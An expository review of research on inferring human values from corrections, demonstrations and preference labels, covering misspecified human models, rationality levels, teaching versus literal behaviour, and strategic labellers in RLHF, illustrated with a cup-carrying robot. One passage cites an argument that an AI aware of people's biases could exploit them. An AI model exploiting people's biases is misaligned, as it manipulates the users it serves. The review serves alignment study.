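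### How much does a learner need to assume?

People can judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way to pursue it. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a learner probably needs only a few such assumptions, though perhaps more than some optimists believe.

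If we assume that people want something and usually act in ways that help them get it, we can rule out the explanations that a person acts purely by reflex or consistently works against their own goals. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, use a model that already assumes this to recover both the players' rewards and how reliably they choose better options, once they have fixed the overall scale of the rewards. But the assumption is too weak to decide between two reasonable explanations, such as a belief that targets are close and a dislike of overshooting.

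Looking inside the person's decision process might provide more evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls when she almost certainly has the better hand. She may want money and have judged her chances from the cards. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have wrongly concluded from his confident behaviour that his hand is better. She makes the same move either way, but the calculation behind it differs. To use this evidence, an observer must already know which part of the calculation represents winning, and nothing in the brain labels that part.

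Separating a person's goals from their mistakes could be dangerous even if it succeeded. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that an AI system that knows people's biases can exploit them without giving anything of value in return. They would rather have the system learn values directly than learn biases first and then deduce values from behaviour. But a system that learns values from behaviour still has to assume something about the biases, and Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge that it will inevitably learn about human irrationality too.

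### What corrections add

Corrections do not rule out the sensible, perverse or reflexive version of the person, because all three make the same corrections. Corrections do show how people react to situations they would not have created themselves, such as a cup at 80 cm, but the theorem already accounts for these reactions. A policy covers every state, including states that only a robot would bring about, and a state can include everything that has happened so far.

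Corrections are more useful to a learner that already assumes the person is sensible and dislikes effort. One push from 80 to 50 cm showed only that g = 50 − 30λ, where g is the ideal height and λ is the weight of effort. If the same person also pushes the cup from 60 to 40 cm, the effort model gives g = 40 − 20λ. Only λ = 1 and g = 20 satisfy both equations. The person's demonstrations might never include a cup at either starting height.

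But this calculation assumes that the penalty for moving the cup comes from the effort of pushing, which is part of the planner. The person might instead dislike departures from the robot's original plan, whoever makes them, and then the penalty is part of the reward. The person would push the same way in either case. But the robot should carry the cup at 20 cm if the person dislikes pushing, and at 50 cm if the person dislikes departures from the plan and the robot had planned on 80 cm.

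People can also correct their own corrections. If someone pushes the cup down to 10 cm and then lifts it to 20 cm, the first movement looks like a mistake, but the second may be the mistake instead, or the person may have changed their mind. The perverse and reflexive versions of the person would also make both movements. A learner could assume that a later correction overrides an earlier one. This makes sense for a slip of the hand, but less sense for a smoker who throws away their cigarettes in the morning and buys more in the evening.

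*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether a reward function can represent human preferences at all, partly because people construct their preferences. Someone who has never thought about how high a robot should carry a cup may form a preference only while pushing the robot. Their second correction would then show what they want now, not a goal they had failed to express in the first.

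## How far does a small error in the model of the person distort the reward?

A designer may choose a sensible kind of human model and still get its details wrong. Suppose a person cares equally about the height and the tilt of a cup, so both weights are 1. The robot's wrist is awkward to turn, so the person moves the height in the right direction 88 per cent of the time, but the tilt only 73 per cent of the time. In both cases, the right and wrong movements differ by one unit of the feature. Under the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the odds of moving the right way equals β times the weight:

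ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2 = β · θ_height

ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1 = β · θ_tilt

The person cares equally about height and tilt, but has a β of 2 for height and 1 for tilt. A learner that uses the same β for both features infers that height matters twice as much as tilt. Changing the shared β doesn't correct this ratio, because β = 1 gives weights of 2 and 1, while β = 2 gives 1 and 0.5. More corrections only make the learner more confident in the wrong ratio.

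The mistake matters when the robot has to trade one feature against the other. Suppose one plan carries the cup one unit closer to the right height than another plan, but tilts it 1.5 units more. This plan is worse by 0.5 under the person's weights but better by 0.5 under the learned weights, so the robot chooses it.

The robot cannot detect the error from the two success rates, because the learned weights predict both exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this *behavioural misspecification*, meaning that the behaviour did not come from the assumed decision model. The model still implies a well-defined reward, but that reward may differ from the person's own.

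A separate β for each feature would solve the problem if the robot knew the values. But β and the feature's weight appear only as a product, so the robot would need to learn from another source how hard each feature is to control. Bobu and colleagues estimated β feature by feature, but only to judge whether the robot's model included the feature the person was correcting.

Noise of this kind is also hard to filter out. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated teachers whose errors in comparing trajectories depended on the trajectories' features. Because the errors were correlated with the features, they could be harder to detect than uniform errors for an algorithm designed to remove uniform noise. The study did not include corrections or human teachers.

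### Which mistakes leave the reward sound

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes in a human model are harmless. The learner's model is a planner f, but the person really has a different planner, g. Given unlimited data, the learner sees the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and settles on some reward R_h that would explain it under its own model:

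f(R_h) = g(R*)

The two researchers judge R_h by two standards. The weaker requires R_h to have the same optimal policies as R*. The stricter requires R_h to rank all policies in the same order as R*, which matters if the robot cannot reach an optimal policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

They applied both standards to three common models. One of these, *maximum causal entropy*, assumes that people maximise their reward plus α times the randomness of their choices.

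| What the learner assumes | Departures that preserve the optimal policies | Departures that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The person is optimal | None | None, and even a correct model does not fix the ranking |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a different β |
| The person maximises causal entropy | A different α, and others that have no simple description | Only a different α |

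The Boltzmann model is thus much safer than assuming optimal behaviour. A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same equivalence, and adds that an expert with the wrong β has a loss that grows with the square of the mismatch.

Using the wrong formula for people's choices is more serious than using the wrong β. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulated a demonstrator who was still learning which options give the highest rewards. Errors from a wrong prior generally shrank as observations accumulated, but an error remained when the observer assumed the wrong rule for turning values into choices.

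The person with the awkward wrist control meets the weaker standard but not the stricter one. They usually move each feature the right way, so the learned reward favors the right direction for both. It leads to errors only in a new task that requires a trade-off between height and tilt. Skalse and Abate show that none of the three models guarantees a sound reward after the task's dynamics change, even when the model of the person is correct.

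### Small mistakes with large effects

The standards of 2023 treat a nearly correct reward and a completely wrong one as equal failures. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure how far apart two rewards are. They first strip from each reward whatever has no effect on the ranking of policies, then scale what remains to length 1. If s(R) is the result, the distance is

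d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they are exact opposites. If height and tilt are treated as perpendicular directions of equal length, the true weights (1, 1) and the learned weights (2, 1) are 18 degrees apart, which gives a distance of 0.16.

A model f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if the learner's reward always lies within ε of the true one:

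if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

The full definition also requires that f and g differ, that g never produces behaviour that is impossible under f, and that the learner comes within ε when its model is correct. The paper's first theorem applies to any model in which two rewards that produce the same behaviour are at distance 0, as is true of the Boltzmann model. Such a model is ε-robust to a different g exactly when

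g(R) = f(t(R)), with d(R, t(R)) ≤ ε for every R

The person must behave as the model would predict for someone with a slightly different reward, t(R). The person who corrects height more reliably than tilt behaves like a Boltzmann-rational person with twice the weight on height. This moves the reward by at most 0.17 whatever the true weights are, which limits the learner's error.

But a designer rarely knows t, so it would be more useful to know that any small error in predicting behaviour leads to a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds only if very different rewards always produce noticeably different behaviour. If any reward is possible, no continuous model meets this condition, so neither the Boltzmann nor the causal entropy model does.

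When preferences are weak, a small error in the model of the person can reverse the inferred reward. With β = 1, a person who prefers one option by 0.001 chooses it 50.025 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.975 per cent of the time. An error of 0.05 percentage points can therefore make the learner infer the exact opposite of the true reward, at a distance of 1. This hardly matters if the person is nearly indifferent, but it matters a great deal if they care strongly and choose carelessly, and the choices look the same in both cases.

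The results on discounting are more surprising. In 2024, the two researchers found that however close the learner's discount factor is to the correct one, the learned reward can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true reward, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The only exception is a world in which actions make no difference. In 2023, they had shown that a learner with the wrong discount factor may infer the wrong optimal policy, but they had expected a nearly correct factor to give a nearly correct reward.

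Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 but the person's is 0.98. Suppose the reward also includes a bonus of 990 for entering one corner of the table and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.99, the later penalty is worth 990 and cancels the bonus, so the learner's model predicts the same behaviour with or without these terms, and no data can rule them out. At 0.98, the penalty is worth 980, so each visit to the corner gains 10. A robot that plans with the person's discount factor could go to the corner for a reward that the person never cared about. However small the gap between the discount factors, a large enough bonus and penalty would produce the same gain.

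Errors in the learner's model of the dynamics have a similar effect. If the model gives an action two equally likely outcomes, adding 1,000 to the reward for one and subtracting 1,000 from the other doesn't change its predictions of what people will do. If the real odds are 51 to 49 in favor of the first outcome, these changes raise the action's expected reward by 20.

Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors, and that people should be cautious about using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what someone wants. Their examples need a learner that can represent strange rewards, such as a huge bonus for entering a corner. A robot whose reward has only weights for height and tilt cannot represent that bonus. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may remove some of the worst cases, as long as the true reward is still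 included. Most correction studies use robots with such restricted rewards, which prevents some of these errors but means the reward may lack a feature the person cares about.

### A bound on the damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they too began with a negative result. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a person who is almost identical to the model but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half of the largest possible. This holds even though every action in the data is the one the person is most likely to take.

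In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on a single parameter θ. The person behaves exactly as the learner assumes unless θ is below 0.001, when they become a billion times as likely to pick a number in a tiny interval around the one in the data. The learner attributes the choice to an ordinary preference for that number, when the real explanation is that θ is below 0.001. If the interval is narrow enough, the person and the model hardly differ overall.

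Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, because their oddities have to coincide with the actions that the learner happens to observe. Their main theorem excludes them by two assumptions. One is that the data single out the true parameters. The other is *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

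E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

where θ̃ are the inferred parameters and θ* the true ones. The KL divergence here compares the person's real policy π* with the model π̃ in the states that the person visits. A better model of the person therefore gives a better guarantee. Since the error on the left is squared, halving the distance between the inferred and true parameters requires a quarter of the divergence.

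The researchers tested how errors in the human model affect the inferred reward, using simulated people in three small grid worlds, each with lava and a nearby waypoint worth 1. The learner had to infer the value of a more distant goal. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others were too short-sighted. In a lunar lander game, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from pilots who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. In all these tests, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

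The researchers also collected lunar lander demonstrations from ten people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these people and treated it as the true human behaviour. The learner's model initially assumed near-optimal behaviour, and the researchers gradually mixed the imitation policy into it. The reward error fell without sudden jumps as the model came closer to that policy.

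This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown weight, so the learner could not get the ratio between two weights wrong, as it did with height and tilt. All the data also came from demonstrations rather than corrections.

### Why both conclusions can be right

The cup that a person pushes only part of the way shows how an error can have a bound and still be large. If the ideal height is g and the weight of effort is λ, a person who starts pushing at 80 cm stops at

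h = (g + 80λ) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 9, someone whose ideal height is 20 cm stops at 74 cm, and someone whose ideal height is 30 cm stops at 75 cm. If the arm springs back up by 1 cm when people let go and the learner doesn't account for this, its estimate of the ideal height is wrong by 2 cm when λ = 1 and by 10 cm when λ = 9.

The error in the inferred reward is proportional to the mistake in the model of the person, as Hong and colleagues would expect. If stopping points scatter around h with a standard deviation of σ, then c = 1/((1 + λ)²σ²), and their bound gives exactly these errors. But 1 + λ has no upper limit. As people become less willing to push, their behaviour depends less on what they want, and a small mistake distorts the reward more. Skalse and Abate describe this problem, in which very different rewards produce nearly the same behaviour.

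Hong and colleagues show that the divergence between model and person grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor, so their theorem also limits the reward error. This does not contradict the other result on the discount factor, because the theorem assumes strong log-concavity, which requires every change in the reward parameters to change behaviour. The bonus and penalty at the corner of the table change the reward without changing the behaviour that the learner expects, so the assumption rules them out. The bound can also be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it allows a divergence of 400, which is too high for a useful guarantee.

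The two groups also measure error differently, with Hong and colleagues using the squared distance between the learned and true weights. Suppose a learner doubles both weights, from (1, 1) to (2, 2). The robot's behaviour doesn't change, and Skalse and Abate's distance is 0, but the squared distance is 2. If the learner doubles only the weight of height, the robot makes bad trade-offs, but the squared distance is only 1. Skalse and Abate criticise the squared distance for this reason. They also call strong log-concavity an opaque condition because nobody has shown how often it holds. Hong and colleagues give a navigation problem in which it fails, and acknowledge that better measures of reward error exist.

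Someone building a robot would therefore benefit from knowing how strongly people's corrections depend on what they want. The theorems apply to corrections in principle, since a rule for when and how to push is also a policy, but neither group tested them on corrections.

### A different β for each kind of feedback

According to Skalse and Abate, a wrong β does no harm if the learner sees a person's entire policy. But β matters when a robot receives only five corrections, because it determines how much weight the robot gives them and, if the robot also learns from other feedback, how much weight it gives each kind. For example, a person might demonstrate clumsily but compare two trajectories accurately. If the robot uses the same β for both, it gives the demonstrations too much weight or the comparisons too little.

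Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. In a calibration phase, they gave the person a known reward to pursue and found the β that made the person's feedback most likely. The robot then used this value to learn an unknown reward. In small grid worlds, 20 pieces of calibration feedback from a simulated Boltzmann-rational person were enough for the robot to do about as well as if it had known the true β. When the person was very unreliable, using the fitted β led to much lower regret than using the usual default of 1.

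Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person makes a choice whose reward is 1 lower than that of the best choice. Under the true reward, the probability of that choice is at most exp(−β), which is 0.37 when β = 1 and 0.000045 when β = 10. With β = 10, the robot therefore nearly rules out the true reward after a single mistake. If β is too low, the robot learns slowly and stays closer to its prior. When the person never errs, the true reward remains among the most likely explanations whatever β the robot assumes.

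A fitted β also reduced regret for some systematic biases. It helped when simulated people were short-sighted or judged an experience mainly by its most intense moment, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, a learner that knew the exact bias often did much better.

β also affects which question the robot should ask. A demonstration is a choice among many trajectories, so it seems bound to reveal more than a comparison of two. Ghosal and colleagues found that this is true only for fairly reliable people. An unreliable person who demonstrates may end up with one of many uninformative trajectories, whereas a comparison restricts them to two that the robot has picked to be informative. With a wrong β, the robot may keep requesting demonstrations from someone who is bad at giving them.

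Seven people then gave both kinds of feedback in a grid world where the controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. The researchers fitted β on four known rewards and tested it on a fifth. Fitting improved what the robot learned from demonstrations, and it helped most when the robot could choose which feedback to request. Fitting made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

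This study's closest equivalent to corrections was emergency stops, all of which were simulated. The simulated person could see the robot's whole plan in advance and pick the best moment to stop it, which real people can rarely do. The Boltzmann formula may not even fit real interventions. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier intervention method for assuming Boltzmann-rational actions without checking whether people decide that way.

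### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they haven't noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

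The researchers sorted such mistakes by whether the learner's set of options was smaller than the person's, larger, or partly different, and by whether the best option was open to the person. They simulated people giving demonstrations in four grid worlds with lava, with 24 trials for each kind of mistake. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

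| Class | The learner's options | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All of the person's and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly different | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All of the person's and more | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partly different | No | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes did not affect the robot's behaviour. The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the two sets of options turns one kind of mistake into the other. The person chooses the same best option from either set, so any loss in one case is an equal gain in the other.

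Class B3 did the most damage, with regret as high as 24.7 in one trial. Only in this class can the person's choice be the worst of all the options the learner considers, and when it is, the learner infers the opposite of the truth. Suppose someone wants the cup at 20 cm but cannot reach below 50 cm, so they push it from 80 to 50. If the learner assumes they could have chosen any height from 0 to 100 cm, it infers an ideal of 50 cm, which is a B2 mistake. If it assumes every push ends somewhere between 20 and 50 cm, the person seems to have picked the highest option. The learner then concludes that they want the cup as high as possible, which is a B3 mistake.

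The researchers chose most of the option sets at random but also tested one realistic bias. A simulated person considered only demonstrations that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. The learner assumed the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. This single extra option led to a regret of 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that learners assume too many options rather than too few, since this makes B3 mistakes less likely. Assuming more options doesn't prevent B2 mistakes, such as concluding that a person with a short reach wants the cup at 50 cm. They left corrections to future work, although the problem is probably harder for corrections because the person's options depend on more than the task. A demonstrator's options depend mainly on the task, but those of someone pushing a moving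 arm also depend on where they stand, how strong they are and how quickly they notice that something is wrong.

### When mistakes reveal more than perfect behaviour

A robot can learn from people's mistakes if it knows how they tend to err. If a person always corrected both height and tilt in the right direction, the robot could infer only that both matter. With error rates of 12 per cent for height and 27 per cent for tilt, it can infer that the two weights are equal, provided it knows that the person's β is 2 for height and 1 for tilt.

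Chan, Critch and Dragan studied this effect systematically in *Human irrationality*. They simulated irrational people by changing one part at a time of the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the rewards and states that may follow it. For example, a smaller discount factor produces a short-sighted person, and inflated chances of good outcomes produce an optimist. The simulated people gave demonstrations in 20 random tasks, each with 64 possible rewards, and the learner had the correct model of each person. The study compared eight kinds of irrationality, including Boltzmann noise. For every kind except a distorted perception of gains and losses, the learner inferred the reward better at some strength of the irrationality than it did from perfectly rational behaviour.

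A driving simulation shows why this happens. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged into traffic in almost the same way under all four, so the learner gained almost no information (0.004 out of a possible 1.39). When it planned only three steps ahead, it merged if it cared little about speed but left the road to overtake if it cared a lot, and the learner gained 0.696, about half the maximum.

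The benefit depends on having the right model. When the learner assumed these biased people were Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. Ghosal and colleagues found that a Boltzmann model can cope with short-sighted people, but they fitted β to each person's behaviour. Fitting β helps because a low β keeps the learner close to its prior when the model explains the person badly.

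The model of the person doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. A learner that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a fixed planning horizon instead of heavy discounting, also did better. All the people were simulated, because researchers cannot assign a bias to a human participant or check the inferred reward against what the participant wants.

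*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) reaches a similar result for people who misunderstand what they see. In one example, an evaluator misses a security flaw in a program and gives feedback as if the flaw were not there. Such feedback can leave the true reward ambiguous, but the learner can sometimes recover the reward if it knows what the evaluator believed about the program, including which features they thought were present. For corrections, the learner would need to know what the person believed the robot was about to do.

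## What happens when people correct strategically?

People have beliefs about how a robot learns and what it will do next, and these beliefs can change how they correct it. Feedback is *strategic* if a person chooses it for its effect on what the system learns rather than to express their preferences directly.

Take the person who wants the cup at 20 cm and minds effort with λ = 1. For a single run, they push it from 80 cm to 50 cm and stop. Now suppose they expect the robot to carry the cup wherever they leave it for the next nine runs as well. The height matters ten times over but they push only once, so they minimise

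10(h − 20)² + (h − 80)²

and let go at about 25.5 cm. They push further than the current run is worth to them because they want to teach the robot. Whether this works depends on whether the robot learns in the way they expect. If it uses the effort model with λ = 1 and assumes that they cared only about the current run, it infers an ideal of −29 cm, below the table.

Someone who shares the robot with other people may exaggerate their corrections for another reason: to pull it towards their own ideal at the others' expense. A better model of each person doesn't remove this conflict, because people who compete over a robot want different outcomes, whereas a teacher and a robot share a goal and only have to understand each other.

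### Teaching as part of the task

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models teaching as a game between a person and a robot. The person knows the reward parameters θ, and the robot has only a prior over them. At each step, both see the state of the world, each chooses an action, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Because this reward is based on what the person wants, a robot that learns someone wants coffee in the morning makes coffee for them rather than wanting it for itself. The reward has no term for teaching or learning, but *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out that the person still has an incentive to behave informatively, because a robot that knows more is more helpful.

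In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose that θ = 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Suppose also that the robot assumes the person simply picks the most valuable option.

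| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1 from the robot's work. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, but a person who takes the robot into account does so whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55 (41/92 and 51/92). A robot that expects this still does best by making 50 of each in reply, so neither has a reason to change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption of expert demonstrations.

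They also simulated a person who steered a robot around a grid while it watched. An expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teacher chose the trajectory τ that maximised

θ·Φ(τ) − η‖Φ_θ − Φ(τ)‖²

where Φ_θ is the feature totals that the robot would expect from someone with weights θ, and η sets how much teaching matters compared with immediate reward. In the researchers' illustration, the teacher visited both rewarding areas. Over 500 random rewards, the robot had lower regret after watching the teacher, even though it used maximum-entropy IRL, which makes no allowance for teaching. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed that the person was moderately reliable. A robot that expects perfect behaviour predicts the same trajectory for many different rewards, which leaves a teacher no way to tell them apart.

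The best pair of policies in such a game assumes that the two players can coordinate before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can programme a person in this way. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) adds that in an efficient solution, the person might just transmit the parameters to the robot. In the cup example, the two could agree that two taps on the arm mean 20 cm, and the robot would have nothing left to infer. The problem is hard because real people and robots begin without such a code.

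*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made larger games solvable and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. In its solutions, the person taught through their actions and the robot interpreted those actions as teaching. The person obtained more reward as a result, given that the robot had the right model of the teacher.

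### Do people teach when someone is watching?

Most people would choose 2, 18 and 202 over 2, 2 and 2 as examples of even numbers, although both sets are correct. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, apply this idea to demonstrations. Their model of a teacher chooses a trajectory j with probability

P_show(j | R) ∝ P_observe(R | j)^α

where P_observe(R | j) is the probability that an observer would assign to the reward R after seeing j, if the observer assumed that the person was just doing the task. The larger α is, the more strongly the teacher favours the most informative trajectories.

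In one experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Reaching the goal was enough to show the partner where it was, but the second group still tended to choose routes that ruled out the other goals early. They did so on 1.82 of every three relevant trials, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

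In the other experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points, so there were eight possible rewards. People who were showing walked over a wider variety of safe colours and revisited tiles more often, on average 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the others. A standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards better from their trajectories, even though it assumes people act efficiently and going back and forth is inefficient.

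People gave up little by teaching in this experiment, since safe tiles carried no penalty and the two groups won similar numbers of points. Pushing a heavy robot arm takes more effort with every extra centimetre, so we can't infer from this study how much effort people will put into teaching by correction. Li and colleagues' grocery task also required people to look ahead, but they were planning how to move the bag, which they could have done without thinking about what the robot would learn.

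### Should a robot expect people to teach?

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two ways for a robot to interpret the same human behaviour. A *literal* robot assumes the person is just pursuing the reward, and a *pedagogic* robot assumes the person is teaching a literal robot.

Suppose a robot is learning whether it may cross the grass by watching where a person walks. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, whereas a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The person takes the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, goes from even odds to a two-thirds probability that grass is forbidden. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, becomes certain, because a teacher would have taken the grass if it were allowed. The pedagogic robot may therefore have ruled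 out the truth after one walk if the person was literal, while the literal robot is only less sure than it could be if the person was teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove that the same asymmetry holds in every game where the person and the robot share a reward. Let U be that reward, H₀ and H₁ a literal and a pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ the matching robots. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

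The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. Mistaking a literal person for a pedagogic one is therefore never better than the reverse.

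The second inequality requires people to tailor their corrections to the learning rule their robot uses. The person who left the cup at 25.5 cm was teaching a robot that copies heights, and the same correction would have misled a robot that models effort. Real users rarely know which rule a robot uses, so they seem likely to make this kind of mistake when correcting one.

The researchers tested the theory on human data, using the coloured-tile experiments of Ho and colleagues. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when people were teaching, although the difference was not significant. In simulations with people who behaved exactly like the model of a teacher, the pedagogic robot had done better.

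One reason is that not everyone taught. Only 70 per cent of the people in the showing group fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When the researchers simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains part of the gap, but at 90 per cent the pedagogic robot would still have done better than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

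Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people's behaviour didn't help. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse conclusions about the reward. Shah and colleagues' learner similarly predicted people well without learning what they wanted. Milli and Dragan suggest designers might do better to build simple robots that are easy to teach. The evidence for this comes from one grid task with eight possible rewards, and it concerns demonstrations, not corrections.

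### Pulling a shared robot

So far the person and the robot have had the same objective. Now suppose two people share a robot that carries cups. It asks each of them for an ideal height between 0 and 100 cm and uses the average. Their true ideals are 20 and 60 cm.

If both people are honest, the robot carries cups at 40 cm. But the person who wants 60 cm can get it by reporting 100. The person who wants 20 cm can respond by reporting 0, which brings the average down to 50. Neither can then do better, because one would have to report less than 0 and the other more than 100. The cup ends up 30 cm from one person's ideal and 10 cm from the other's, while honest reports would have left it 20 cm from both. If each person's loss is the square of the distance, the total loss rises from 800 to 1,000.

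The robot has also stopped learning anything useful, since it would end up at 50 cm for any two people whose ideals lie on opposite sides of 50. Better statistics wouldn't help, because each report is precise but false. Averaging doesn't remove unintended systematic errors either, such as always steering too late, but unlike exaggeration, those errors don't change when a designer changes the learning rule.

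With three people, the robot can use the median, the middle report. If the true ideals are 20, 30 and 60 cm, the median is 30. The person who wants 60 cm gains nothing by reporting 100, because 30 is still in the middle. They could change the median only by reporting less than 30, which would lower the cup. Similarly, the person who wants 20 cm could only raise it, and the third person already has their ideal. Reporting honestly is therefore a best choice for everyone, whatever the others report. A learning rule with this property is *strategyproof*.

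The median is strategyproof here because everyone prefers heights closer to their own ideal. It also doesn't depend on how far the others are from the middle. The robot would stay at 30 cm if the highest ideal were 100 cm instead of 60 cm, even though the person with that ideal would be much worse off.

### Strategic preference labels

Most AI systems learn from more complicated feedback than a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people called labellers compare pairs of outputs, and the system learns a reward from their choices. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when labellers choose their answers to influence the result.

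In their model, each of k labellers has their own weights on a set of known features and compares n pairs that someone else has selected. Honest labellers choose between the options according to the Boltzmann model. A strategic labeller answers as an honest labeller with different weights would. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward across all labellers.

Two labellers are enough to show the problem. One cares only about feature 1 and the other only about feature 2. Option A provides ½ of each feature, and option B provides ¾ of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both labellers are honest, an existing method that maximises average reward picks A, and each receives ½. If the first labeller pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, A appears to be worth nothing to them. The method then picks B, which gives the first labeller ¾ and the second nothing.

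A single labeller can do far more damage than this. Suppose one person very slightly prefers plan B and everyone else wants plan A. Only plan B uses the robot's left arm, which nobody cares about. That person claims the strongest preference for using the left arm that the system allows. If the others' preferences are weak enough, this claim outweighs all of them combined. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example with this structure to prove that average reward can fall from almost the highest possible to almost zero.

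A designer could insist on a strategyproof method, but the researchers show that with k labellers and no restrictions on their preferences, such a method cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average reward. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If people can have any preferences over three or more possible outcomes, the only strategyproof rule without randomness is a dictatorship, which always follows the same person's first choice.

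Ten people might each have a different favourite plan, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to the others, but share a second choice worth nearly 1 to everyone. The second choice would produce a total reward of nearly 10, while a dictator's favourite would produce about 1. Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help, because every favourite has the same low total.

The median rule for cups avoids this result because it restricts people's preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a restriction that suits many features, assuming that the system can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one, so only the signs of the weights matter.

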